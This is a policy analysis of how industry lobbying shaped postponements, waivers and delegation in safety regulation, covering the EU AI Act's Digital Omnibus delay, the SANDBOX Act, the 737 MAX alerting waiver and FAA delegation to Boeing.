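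On 3 July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the Commission for a two-year "clock-stop", as Kroet (2025), in *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*, reported. The letter came from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition led by the investment firm General Catalyst. The list of signatories on its website has 58 names, among them the heads of Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and the AI developer Mistral. Five represent associations, including ASD, the aerospace and defence association. (Kroet mentions Siemens, but the list has Siemens Energy, a separate company.)

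The signatories wanted to pause the duties for high-risk AI systems, which were due to take effect in August 2026, and those for general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. The duties for general-purpose models were due within a month, and the Commission had yet to publish the code of practice meant to help developers follow them. The signatories wanted time both to comply and "for further simplification of the new rules". Such a pause would have let companies put off their preparations while they lobbied for lighter duties.

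The Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier answered the next day that the Commission would not stop the clock, grant a grace period or pause the rules. He explained that the Parliament and the Council had written the dates into law and that the Commission had to enforce them. Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025) noted that companies and several EU countries had been pressing for a pause.

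Regnier had more trouble with a question about the standards. According to the transcript in the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025), a journalist cited an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. She had apparently promised the standards within a month and suggested that companies should have a year to comply once they were final. The journalist objected that nobody expected the standards before summer 2026. Regnier replied that they would be ready when they were ready, and that the Commission was not developing them. If the journalist was right, the safety duties could not start before summer 2027 if companies were to get the year Virkkunen suggested.

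On 9 July, 43 organisations, including Amnesty International and the European consumer organisation BEUC, and nine individual experts wrote to the Commission to oppose any delay. Their letter, EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), calls the argument about standards "especially regrettable" because, in the signatories' view, industry was mainly responsible for the late standards. It cites a report on industry's influence over the standards but gives no evidence of who held up the work.

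The organisations also warned that a proposal to change dates lets legislators amend the rest of the law too. They pointed to the EU's first "omnibus" package, on corporate sustainability, which in their view had gone far beyond simplification. That package had also led the European Ombudsman to investigate how the Commission prepared it. The organisations asked for a full impact assessment and a public consultation before any change to the AI Act.

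### From a conditional date to a fixed one

On 19 November 2025, the Commission used the Digital Omnibus to propose the delay its spokesman had ruled out in July. According to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*, Virkkunen said that "standards, specifications and guidelines" had to be in place first and denied that the Commission was retreating from the rules.

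The proposal tied the start of the duties to the readiness of compliance aids such as standards, and set a latest start date in case these were never finished. For the listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, that date fell at the end of 2027. This design followed from the argument for delay, since companies would have had to comply soon after the standards were finished. However, companies could not have known in advance when their documentation had to be ready. Because industry helps draft the standards, it would also have had some influence over when its duties began, though the latest date limited how much it could gain from working slowly.

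The Parliament and the Council both chose fixed dates instead. These are easier to plan for, but the start of the duties no longer depends on when the standards are ready. If the drafting committees finish in early 2027, the duties for listed uses will still not begin until December. If the committees are late again, associations can make the same argument for a second postponement.

The final law tries to prevent this. In a recital, which explains the law but is not binding, legislators wrote that the Commission should have the supporting measures in place "in due time". Some will still arrive late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how providers (the companies that develop high-risk AI systems and put them on the market) should monitor those systems after sale. That is three months before the first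 duties begin, much less than the year Virkkunen reportedly had in mind for standards.

### The effect of the approaching date

The duties were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026, and if the amendment had come into force later, companies would have had to comply with them in the meantime. Legislators therefore separated the AI part from the rest of the package and fast-tracked it, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains. The proposed changes to data protection, privacy and cybersecurity law had no such deadline, and the Parliament and the Council were still negotiating them when the AI part became law.

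The Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026. Negotiators expected a deal in late April but did not reach one because they disagreed on how the Act should treat products already covered by their own safety laws, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They reached a deal on 7 May (itcko, *EU AI Omnibus*, 2026). The Parliament approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The Council approved it on 29 June.

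The law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and came into force on 27 July, six days before the duties were originally due to begin. EU laws normally come into force 20 days after publication, which would have been 13 August, so the drafters shortened the wait to three days. The whole process took 250 days, whereas the AI Act itself took about three years from the Commission's proposal in 2021 to publication in July 2024.

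In November, a member of Parliament could still have argued for keeping the original date and pressing the Commission and the standards bodies to hurry. By May there was no time for that. Without a deal, the duties would have begun with standards missing and, in some countries, no authority ready to enforce them, so even someone who thought the delay too long had little to gain by blocking it.

But the deadline also put pressure on companies that had delayed spending on compliance because they expected a postponement. They needed the postponement to take effect before the duties did, so their associations had reason to accept a deal that gave them less than they wanted on other points. The result suggests that the associations accepted such a deal.

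### What the associations requested and what they obtained

On 10 April 2026, after both legislators had adopted their positions, 15 associations published their requests for the final talks in BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Besides BSA, the signatories included CCIA Europe, ITI, the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU and the European car makers' association.

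| Request of 10 April 2026 | Final law | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dates for the high-risk duties | Listed uses: from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. AI in products: from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 | Obtained, though both legislators had already agreed to fixed dates |
| Move all product laws in Section A of the Act's Annex I to Section B | Only machinery moved | Obtained in part |
| A 12-month grace period for marking AI-generated content | Four months, until 2 December 2026, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | Obtained in part |
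| The same grace period for new systems | None | Refused |
| A grace period for the separate labelling duties in Article 50(4), such as disclosing deepfakes | None | Refused |
| No registration of systems that the provider judges not to be high-risk | Registration stays, with two fewer items to fill in | Mostly refused |

The request about product laws was the most far-reaching. Annex I of the AI Act lists these laws in two sections. Section A covers products such as medical devices, toys and lifts, and the Act's high-risk duties apply to their AI safety components alongside the product law. For products in Section B, few of the Act's provisions apply directly, and the EU has to write corresponding requirements into the product law. The associations argued that moving all the Section A laws to Section B would avoid duplicate rules without lowering safety. The Parliament, one of the EU's two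 legislators, had proposed the same change, but the negotiators gave industry less than that.

The machinery industry did get the change. The Commission must add requirements to the machinery law that match the AI Act's, and these must apply by 2 August 2028, so machinery makers formally gain a simpler procedure rather than an exemption. Whether the requirements match will depend on how the Commission drafts them. For the products that stayed in Section A, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing law already protects people equally well, and it may limit the AI Act's requirements there. The Parliament or the Council can veto these decisions but cannot amend them. Associations that failed to get their product law moved in April will therefore have a second chance, with far less public scrutiny.

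The associations argued that the code of practice and the guidance on marking were still unfinished. The negotiators accepted a short grace period, but only for systems already on the market. Providers would have to rebuild those systems, whereas they can include marking in new ones from the start. The distinction is sensible, although missing guidance is a problem for both.

The registration requirement covers systems that have a listed use but that the provider judges to pose no significant risk. The provider is exempt from the high-risk duties but must enter the system in a public EU database and document its reasoning, which national authorities can request. The Commission had proposed dropping registration, and the associations wanted negotiators to return to that proposal. The legislators kept the requirement because they considered the database important for public accountability.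 Without the database, outsiders could not easily learn that a company had exempted itself.

The law also includes provisions that the associations had not requested. From 2 December 2026, it prohibits AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, often called "nudifiers", and those that produce child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers general image generators if such output is foreseeable and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The associations supported the ban once it was under discussion and asked only that it be consistent with the Commission's existing guidelines. The law also lets the AI Office, the Commission's AI supervisor, inspect the premises of companies it supervises and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of a company's average daily turnover.

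### The narrower definition of "safety component"

The law also made a change in industry's favour that the April statement does not mention. An AI system in a product can count as high-risk if it is a "safety component". The Act had defined this as a part that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers health and safety, but it had not defined "safety function". Under the new definition, a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose, which the provider determines, is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as user assistance, convenience or performance optimisation no longer qualify as safety components.

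In a lift, for instance, software that detects a person standing between the doors would be a safety component, while software that shortens waiting times usually would not. But the second half of the old definition still applies, so the scheduling software would also count if a fault in it could make the lift move with its doors open, whatever its maker intended. Providers may therefore argue with authorities about what could happen when a system fails, and the outcome will depend largely on who has the burden of proof.

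A change in definition deserves more scrutiny than a new date. The postponed duties will begin in 2027 and 2028 unless legislators act again, but a system that falls outside the new definition will stay outside. The law, which most news reports described as a delay, also weakened companies' duty to train their staff in AI. They previously had to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy", and now have to take measures to support it, without guaranteeing any particular level.

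### Did lobbying cause the delay?

Industry asked for a delay and got one, but this alone is weak evidence of influence. The standards really were late. The second reason given in the law is that member states had been slow to set up the authorities and testing bodies the Act requires. Governments were responsible for that, so they had their own motive to want more time. The Polish paper was circulating a month before the company heads published their letter, and the signatories welcomed the discussion as one already under way.

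The order of these public documents does not rule out earlier private lobbying. TRT World cites media reports that large American and European technology companies had lobbied Brussels since the Act's adoption, and that the US government had also raised concerns. In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory describes a Commission consultation on AI in which all but one of the 11 or 12 participants came from industry. Such access gives companies a chance to persuade officials, but it does not show that they succeeded.

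The Commission's change of position between July and November 2025 looks like better evidence. Journalists already knew on 4 July that the standards might not arrive until summer 2026, so their lateness alone does not explain why the Commission refused a pause then and proposed one in November. But Regnier was describing the law as it stood. At the same briefing he promised to take the concerns of industry and governments seriously and mentioned a simplification package due later in the year, so he may have been leaving room for a decision the Commission had not yet taken.

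Civil society groups say industry helped delay the standards. Testing this claim would require checking the committees' records to see who missed deadlines or reopened settled text.

The company heads wrote their letter before the Commission had proposed anything, so it is a fairer test of influence than the April statement. They asked for a two-year delay and got 16 months for listed uses and 12 for products. They got no delay for general-purpose models, whose duties kept their start date of August 2025. The result is still hard to interpret because people who expect to bargain often ask for more than they need.

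Researchers looking for influence would do better to study changes that late standards cannot explain, and machinery is the best candidate. The associations wanted the same treatment for every product law in Section A, but the law moved only machinery, citing little more than possible overlap and "the specific nature of machinery". Either the overlap is unusually serious for machinery, or machinery makers and their governments argued harder. Comparing their position papers with successive drafts of the law could help show which.

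### The cockpit-alerting deadline for the 737 MAX

The US Congress faced a comparable request in 2022, though from a single manufacturer, Boeing. Congress had passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in 2020, after two fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. It required planes certified after 27 December 2022 to warn pilots of faults with a crew-alerting system that met the latest safety standards. The 737 did not meet them. According to The Columbian's *Congress clears FAA to certify Boeing 737 MAX 7, MAX 10 unchanged*, the FAA had repeatedly excused new versions of this 1960s design from current cockpit standards because the aircraft had proved largely safe in service.

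The MAX 8 and MAX 9 were already certified, but the smaller MAX 7 and the larger MAX 10 were not. In December 2022, the MAX 7 seemed likely to be certified early the next year, and Boeing did not expect the MAX 10 to be certified before late 2023. Missing the deadline would have required an extensive upgrade. *U.S. lawmakers back key Boeing 737 MAX deadline waiver* (Shepardson, 2022) reported that Boeing had lobbied Congress for months. According to The American Prospect (2022), which criticized the exemption, Boeing argued for "commonality", meaning similar alerting systems across the MAX family. This concern is reasonable when the same pilots fly several versions, but it would also justify keeping an old system indefinitely, since each new version would have to match the ones before it.

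On 20 December, a week before the deadline, congressional leaders published a government spending bill of about 4,000 pages that included the exemption. As in Brussels, legislators had little time to consider alternatives. But Boeing had a weaker case for more time than the AI companies did, because the alerting standard already existed and Boeing's own aircraft were late. The provision also let the FAA certify both aircraft without the modern alerting system, which went further than extending the deadline.

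In return, Congress adopted conditions from Senator Maria Cantwell. AIN's *Appropriations Deal Eases Boeing's Max Cert Burden* describes two safety improvements that every MAX must have, including the MAX 8s and MAX 9s that airlines already fly. One is an additional way to monitor the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The other lets pilots switch off the stick shaker, a stall warning that vibrates the controls, when it activates by mistake. Boeing has to pay for the retrofits.

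Congress thus obtained protection against a danger related to the one the waived requirement addressed. The EU's postponement came with no comparable protection. The nudifier ban addresses a different harm, and providers of hiring or credit-scoring systems have no substitute duties in the meantime. Many systems that reach the market before the new dates will also stay exempt from the high-risk rules unless their makers significantly change them.

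The FAA certified the MAX 7 earlier in 2026, according to Boeing, and the MAX 10 on 20 October, nearly four years after the original deadline. Boeing has orders for 1,555 MAX 10s and expects to deliver the first in 2027, according to KJZZ's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026) reports that the FAA required an improved angle-of-attack sensor before approving the aircraft. Boeing describes the MAX 10 as the first commercial airplane certified "to the full extent" of the 2020 Act, but this is true only because Congress had lifted the alerting requirement.

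The weakness in Cantwell's conditions was that the retrofit deadline depended on when the FAA certified the MAX 10. The bill, as quoted by AirInsight, says that starting three years after that certification, airlines may not fly a MAX without the improvements. Every delay to the MAX 10 therefore also postponed the retrofit of planes already carrying passengers. If the FAA had certified the MAX 10 in late 2023, the retrofits would have been due by late 2026, but airlines now have until October 2029.

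## Waivers, sandboxes and approval by silence

A company can ask for permission to depart from a rule instead of waiting for it to be replaced or postponed. Industry associations lobby over the terms of that permission, especially what the applicant must prove, how long the regulator may take and who can overrule its decision. These terms matter most when evidence about a product is limited or the regulator is short of staff, because they then determine whether the product reaches the public.

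### Who has to prove what

To get an ordinary waiver, an applicant has to show that its activity is safe enough without the rule. The rule still applies until the agency agrees, so delay costs the applicant money but doesn't reduce protection. The agency can usually attach conditions and withdraw the waiver if the holder breaks them. An exemption has the same effect but often requires a more formal procedure, with public comment and a test of whether the exemption serves the public interest.

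A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a company offers its product under relaxed rules for a limited time and reports the results to a regulator. According to PYMNTS's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox Proposal in CLARITY Act*, supporters argue that such trials let regulators and companies evaluate a technology before its wider release. But the term covers very different arrangements, from those that mainly add supervision to those that mainly remove a rule.

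Any of these procedures can include a silence clause, which treats an agency that misses its deadline as having consented, so delay favours the applicant. A reasonable argument for such a clause is that without it, an agency can in effect refuse an application by ignoring it, which leaves the applicant with no decision to challenge. US drug regulation has long had a similar rule for clinical trials, which may begin 30 days after the Food and Drug Administration receives the application unless the agency objects. But that agency employs specialists to read the applications, and it can halt a trial at any later point. An agency's silence is not evidence about risk if nobody there has read the application.

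### The SANDBOX Act, clause by clause

Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the SANDBOX Act on 10 September 2025. The full text is in AGORA's *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025). The bill would give the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the White House science office, a year to set up a programme of temporary waivers for AI products, services and business methods.

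The programme would cover almost every federal regulation, including those Congress expressly ordered an agency to write, as well as guidance and even published answers to frequently asked questions. Kraus (2026), in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*, points out that it would not cover federal statutes or state laws. He also lists rules that business groups have asked OSTP to relax. The US Chamber of Commerce wants to reduce lenders' duty to explain why they refused someone credit, since some AI models are hard to interpret. Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, wants generative AI excluded from 2011 guidance on how banks manage the risks of their quantitative models.

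An applicant would have to name each rule it wants waived, explain why, and describe the foreseeable risks and its plans to reduce them. It would also have to argue that the benefits, which can include its own operational efficiency, outweigh the risks. The bill defines those risks narrowly. A health and safety risk is one that is "likely" to cause injury, death or a substantial effect on health, and economic damage means tangible, physical harm to a consumer's property or assets. On a literal reading, the first definition leaves out a small chance of a very large accident, which is what many people fear most from advanced AI. The second leaves out a wrongly refused loan, although some refusals might fall under the bill's third kind of risk, unfair or deceptive trade practices.

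OSTP would pass the application to each agency concerned within 14 days. Each agency would then have 90 days to decide and could request one 30-day extension. It would have to consult the private sector and technical experts, but not the people the product might affect. To refuse, it would have to explain how the waiver could cause harm, how likely that harm is, and why neither partial approval nor a change to the plan would solve the problem. The Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, praised the bill because it "flips the burden onto regulators". That description is broadly right, because an agency that is merely unsure would struggle to write such a refusal, although the applicant would still have to make the first case.

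If the agency misses the deadline, OSTP "shall presume" that it does not object and may go ahead. Before any waiver takes effect, the applicant must sign an agreement with OSTP and the agency on how it will reduce the risks described in the agency's record of decision. The company's public warnings to consumers also draw on that record. An agency that stays silent produces no record, so the agreement and the warnings have no description of risks to draw on. The bill does not specify where the terms would come from instead, or what happens if the agency declines to sign.

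A refused applicant can appeal to OSTP, which has 60 days to decide whether the appeal answers the agency's concerns. If OSTP thinks it does, it approves the waiver over the agency's objection. OSTP may also apply for waivers itself, and any company can then ask to use those that are approved. If an agency refuses one of OSTP's applications, OSTP decides its own appeal. A court could review an agency's decision, a renewal or a revocation, all of which the bill lists as final actions. The list omits waivers that OSTP grants after an agency's silence, which would give opponents of such a waiver an extra point to litigate.

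Each waiver would last two years, with up to four renewals of two years each. OSTP "shall grant" a renewal unless relevant circumstances have materially changed or the company is in breach of its agreement and cannot correct the breach. The agency whose rule is waived has no vote on renewals.

A company would have 72 hours to report any incident that harms a consumer's health or safety, causes economic damage or involves an unfair or deceptive practice. Consumers could still sue for actual damages or a court order, and criminal liability would remain for anything the waiver does not expressly cover. But as long as the company keeps to its agreement, no agency could fine it or suspend its licence for breaking the waived rule.

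Finally, OSTP would send Congress an annual list of waived rules that it wants amended or repealed, and both chambers could approve the changes by simple majority under a fast-track procedure. A temporary waiver could then become a permanent change for everyone. The programme would end after 12 years.

### One application through the calendar

Suppose a lender wants to use a credit model whose refusals it cannot fully explain, and applies for a waiver from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's regulation on explanations. The table assumes that everyone uses all the time allowed, and that OSTP grants the waiver, or the lender appeals, on the first possible day.

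| Step | Time allowed | Days since OSTP received the application |
|---|---|---|
| OSTP sends the application to the bureau | 14 days | 14 |
| Bureau's deadline | 90 days | 104 |
| Bureau's deadline with the extension | 30 days | 134 |
| If the bureau is silent: OSTP supplies the agreement | 45 days | 179 |
| If the bureau refuses: OSTP decides the appeal | 60 days | 194 |
| If the appeal succeeds: OSTP supplies the agreement | 45 days | 239 |

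If the bureau gave reasons for refusing and OSTP overrode it, the lender would thus wait only 60 days longer than if the bureau had not answered. The process is slower if the bureau would approve the plan with certain risks reduced, because the lender then has 60 days to revise it and the bureau has 60 more to review it again.

Once the waiver began, the lender would report to OSTP after 40 days, 30 days after the halfway mark and 30 days before the term ended. The last report would be due on the same day as the lender's renewal notice. OSTP would then have a month to study two years of results before the waiver expired, and the bureau would have no formal role. If it received every renewal, the lender could operate under the waiver for ten years.

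The waiver might still give the lender less than it hoped for, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself entitles people to the reasons for a refusal, and the programme could not waive the statute. Anyone assessing a proposed waiver should therefore check whether the duty comes from the regulation or from the statute it implements.

### Who supported the bill, and where it stands

The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework* has 25 names, including ITI, NetChoice, TechNet, the US Chamber of Commerce, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) and INCOMPAS, an association of internet and communications companies. The associations gave mostly general reasons for their support in *WTAS*, the committee's collection of endorsements. ITI wanted to remove barriers to AI adoption, and INCOMPAS wanted flexibility and a collaborative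 relationship with regulators. SIIA was the most specific about the bill, approving of an OSTP-led mechanism for products whose benefits outweigh their foreseeable risks. None of the associations named a rule that was holding its members back in their published statements.

BSA was more careful. It wrote that sandboxes "can be valuable tools" and thanked Cruz for starting the discussion, but it is not listed as a supporter. The Chamber is listed, but in its statement it also praised sandboxes in general rather than Cruz's proposal.

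Public Citizen's *SANDBOX Act Puts Public Safety on the Chopping Block* objected to the range of rules a company could escape, the 90-day limit, OSTP's power to override agencies and the fast track to repeal. The consumer group described approval after 90 days as automatic. This slightly overstates the bill, because OSTP "may" proceed but does not have to, and the company still needs an agreement. The decision to proceed would still rest with OSTP, whose task under the bill is to promote AI. The Coalition for Sensible Safeguards (2025), an alliance of more than 220 groups, added that applicants rather than regulators would drive the risk assessment.

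Cruz replied that a sandbox is "not a free pass" and that conduct that is illegal without AI would stay illegal with it, according to Biometric Update's *US lawmaker advances new AI regulation bill amid battles over oversight*. His claim holds for statutes, contract law and consumers' lawsuits, but not for the waived rule, because a waiver lets a company do what that rule forbids.

OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, told Cruz at a hearing that he would support the approach, according to Hendrix and Lennett (2025) in *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes SANDBOX Act to Waive Federal Regulations*. But the bill stalled in Cruz's own committee. In June 2026, the legislative tracker Congress Docket still showed no action since the day of introduction on its page *SANDBOX Act* (2025). The committee approved other technology and aviation bills that year, and the Center for American Progress was still arguing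 against this one in September, in *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, so Cruz will also lose his chairmanship.

A narrower sandbox proposal got further. The U.S. Congress' *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* (2025), a bill from two Republican and two Democratic senators, would have each financial regulator run an "AI Innovation Lab". A bank or broker would have to propose another way to meet the purpose of the rule it wanted waived, limits on the size of the trial and an end date. The regulator would have 120 days to decide, and would have to approve the application if the applicant showed that it "more likely than not" met the requirements. The applicant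 would therefore bear the burden of proof, but the standard is low for a risk to the financial system. No White House office could override a refusal. However, Congress.wiki's summary, *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* (2025), warns that approval could be automatic if the regulator missed its deadline.

Senators then put a provision for such labs into the CLARITY Act, a large bill on cryptocurrency. In Americans for Financial Reform's *Letters to Congress* (2026), 78 organisations objected that financial firms already use AI within existing law and need no special permission. On 15 September 2026 the Senate voted against advancing the bill, as PYMNTS's *Senate Voted No on Taking Crypto Seriously. What About Wall Street?* (2026) reported. Attaching a measure to a larger bill worked for the drone deadline in 2024, but it also means that the measure stalls if the larger bill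 does.

### Section 927 waivers for drones

While Congress debated waivers for AI, the FAA began using a new waiver authority for drones. Section 927 of the 2024 reauthorization act lets the agency waive any of its regulations for a drone operation without writing a new rule or going through the exemption procedure. Previously, the FAA could not waive some regulations, so many operators needed exemptions.

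The operator must still show that the flight would not adversely affect safety or would be as safe as under the rule, the same standard the FAA applies to exemptions. The operator no longer has to show that the relief is in the public interest, and the public gets no chance to comment. If the FAA does not answer, the operator may not fly.

In a notice of 1 April 2026, the FAA (2026) argued that the public does not always benefit from notice and comment, and that it can sometimes deal with safety concerns more efficiently without them. Mondaq's *FAA Moves To Activate Section 927 Waiver Authority* sets out four grounds on which an operation may qualify, any one of which appears to be enough:

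- It has little effect on the public, such as a test at a closed site.
- It is infrequent but valuable, such as disaster relief.
- It is a new kind of operation or uses new technology.
- The waiver procedure itself would improve safety, for instance by giving the operator more time to prepare.

The FAA's argument is convincing for a closed test site. It is less convincing for new kinds of operation, because the agency knows least about them and other pilots may know something it has missed. One example is the long dispute over how drones and crewed aircraft should avoid each other under the proposed Part 108 drone rule.

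In November 2026, the FAA used Section 927 to approve a Skyways flight, its first approval of a long-range drone flight from the US coast over the Gulf. According to AVweb's *FAA Approves Long-Range Drone Flight to Offshore Oil Platform*, the plan was to inspect a pipeline route and simulate a delivery. Skyways had already flown round trips of about 50 miles to a German wind farm, so it could offer the FAA a flight record. The approval covers one company and one kind of mission, so a mistake would do limited damage. Section 927 also has a geographic limit, because the FAA cannot waive the international aviation rules that apply more than 12 nautical miles offshore, according to Mondaq's *AUVSI XPONENTIAL Recap*.

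### Exemptions for driverless cars

US carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. A driverless car with ordinary controls can meet these standards, so its maker needs no exemption. Vehicles without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors are harder to certify because several standards assume a human driver.

Section 30113 of title 49 of the US Code lets the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) exempt vehicles from federal safety standards. One ground for exemption is that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies. An exemption on this ground lasts up to two years and covers at most 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months. NHTSA must take public comments and find that the exemption is in the public interest. If it does not rule on a petition, the petition is not approved by default. NHTSA approved Nuro's petition for an unoccupied delivery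 vehicle in February 2020, after about 15 months. It never ruled on General Motors' 2022 petition for the Origin, a shuttle without a steering wheel, and the company withdrew the petition in 2024.

The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, which represents developers of driverless cars and trucks, has sought a higher cap and faster reviews. NHTSA can speed up reviews on its own, and in June 2025 it promised to decide most petitions within months rather than years. That August it used a separate exemption for research and demonstrations to let Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, demonstrate its vehicles, which have no steering wheels, on public roads.

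Only Congress can raise the cap of 2,500 vehicles a year. In 2017 the House passed a bill that would have raised it in stages to 100,000, but the Senate never voted on it. Industry has since turned to the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, which the Chamber still listed in its lobbying report that July. The cap frustrates companies because 2,500 vehicles a year are too few to pay for a factory. But it also protects the public by limiting how many people a faulty design can affect before NHTSA has data from the road. A cap that rose with evidence of safety, for example after a set number of miles without a serious fault, would address both concerns better than a single higher number.

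### Sandboxes under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required every EU member state to have at least one AI sandbox by August 2026. Unlike Cruz's, these sandboxes mostly add supervision. Under Article 57, a provider develops and tests its system for a limited time, normally before selling it, under a plan agreed with a national authority. The authority gives guidance on how to comply and can suspend the tests, temporarily or permanently, if it finds a significant risk that nobody can adequately reduce. Participants remain liable for harm to others, but a provider that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith faces no administrative fines under the Act and receives a report it can use to demonstrate compliance.

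The incentive is weaker than that of an exemption from the rules. A start-up unsure how to comply has the most to gain from involving a regulator, while a company that expects little enforcement may see no reason to do so.

The EU also has a silence clause, in Article 60, for testing high-risk AI systems in real conditions outside a sandbox. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, a quarter of the time an American agency could have under the SANDBOX Act, the provider may begin unless national law rules out tacit approval. But the test is limited to six months, with one possible extension of six more, and participants must generally give informed consent. After a serious incident, the provider must fix the problem immediately or suspend the test. A short review is easier to defend when the permission is also short and the authority can stop the activity.

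### Signs that a fast track is failing

The first thing to ask for is the number of approvals that no official reviewed. Agencies often miss their deadlines for rules, and although a waiver takes less work, an agency could receive hundreds of applications. The SANDBOX Act provides no money for reviewers. OSTP's annual report to Congress would give the numbers of applications and approvals, but would not have to separate reviewed approvals from those granted by silence. A legislator could require that breakdown at no cost, or have the review period start only when the agency has the staff to review the application.

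Renewals can also show whether a trial has become an exemption in practice. A trial exists to produce evidence, so each renewal should depend on what the last two years showed, including how many people used the product and how many it harmed. If a programme renews nearly every waiver and its files contain the same risk assessment each time, it is granting exemptions. The SANDBOX Act makes this more likely because renewal is the default. OSTP could treat bad results as a material change in circumstances, but it would not have to.

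The clearest warning sign is a waiver that continues unchanged after a serious incident. Under the SANDBOX Act, a company that reported an injury within 72 hours and kept to its agreement would keep its waiver, because only a breach of the agreement would allow OSTP to revoke it. An agency could guard against this by writing a stopping condition into the agreement, but only if it had responded in time to influence the terms. OSTP would also have to give the company 30 days to correct a breach before revoking the waiver. By contrast, California's motor vehicle department suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, 22 days after one of its driverless cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023.

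## Letting manufacturers approve their own designs

Delegation, unlike a waiver, keeps the safety rule in force but lets the manufacturer's own staff decide on the regulator's behalf whether a product meets it. American aircraft makers and their associations lobbied for years to expand delegation, and in October 2018 Congress gave them much of what they wanted. Later that month a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, and another crashed in Ethiopia the following March. The crashes killed 346 people. Critics have linked them to the lobbying, though the dates support only part of that charge.

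### How delegation works

The FAA has delegated safety findings for more than 50 years. At first it relied largely on individual designees, engineers it appointed to carry out examinations, inspections and tests on its behalf. Some were independent consultants, while others worked for the manufacturer whose designs they checked. Each dealt regularly with a contact at the FAA.

A 2005 FAA rule created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which the agency authorises a whole company, which then sets up a unit to do the work. An experienced company such as Boeing could choose the unit's members with little FAA involvement. Boeing had about 1,500 designees, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation. These designees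 dealt with the FAA's engineers through Boeing managers, so the engineers had far fewer enquiries to handle but also heard less. An engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that designees used to know they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that this check had gone.

The FAA still issues the type certificate and remains responsible for the aircraft's safety. At the start of a project, its policy is to keep the findings on new or safety-critical features and leave familiar, low-risk ones to designees, but it can hand over more as the project goes on. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft. This percentage counts all activities equally, so it does not show how many critical decisions the FAA delegated.

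Regulators delegate certification partly because they are short of staff. The watchdog group POGO reports in *How the FAA Ceded Aviation Safety Oversight to Boeing* that the FAA says it "doesn't have the resources" to certify every new design. The people who build a flight-control computer also usually understand it better than a visiting official. The same shortages of staff and expertise make the delegated work hard to supervise. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 42 or 45 employees, depending on the count, and only about half were engineers.

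### The laws of 2012 and 2018

In 2012 Congress ordered the FAA to streamline certification and to consider how to expand the use of designees. Claims Journal reported in 2019 that lobbying by Boeing and other manufacturers had done much to spur this expansion. The manufacturers argued that slow approvals put them at a disadvantage against foreign competitors.

The 2012 law also required the FAA to work with industry on the problem, so the agency set up a committee. Ali Bahrami, the FAA manager responsible for large aircraft, and Christine Thompson of Boeing chaired it. The committee called for "full utilization of available delegation" in its report. Congressional aides later used the report, which industry had helped write, as a reference when they drafted the next law.

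The fullest account of that drafting is The New York Times' *Before Deadly Crashes, Boeing Pushed for Law That Undercut Oversight* (2019). Its reporters interviewed more than 50 people and read drafts and memos. From 2014, Boeing, GAMA and AIA told Congress that FAA employees interpreted rules arbitrarily and held up production. Ray Conner, who ran Boeing's airliner division, complained in 2015 that approvals took too long even for seats and bathrooms. The complaint was fair, and FAA officials agreed that they should concentrate on new and high-risk systems, but they disagreed with industry about how easily the FAA could take work back from manufacturers.

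Industry won that point in the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018. Section 212 requires the FAA to fully delegate the functions listed in a company's procedures manual. The FAA approves the manual, so it keeps some control at the outset. But to limit a function later, it must first inspect or investigate and find that safety requires the limit. Previously, officials could take work back if they were concerned about safety.

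Other clauses dealt with the FAA's own conduct. Disputes that delay certification now go automatically to managers at the FAA and the company, as GAMA had proposed in a 2015 memo. An advisory committee sets performance goals for the FAA. When the FAA announced the committee's members in 2019, 17 came from industry and two from unions. The industry members included Beth Pasztor, the Boeing executive who had led the company's ODA unit.

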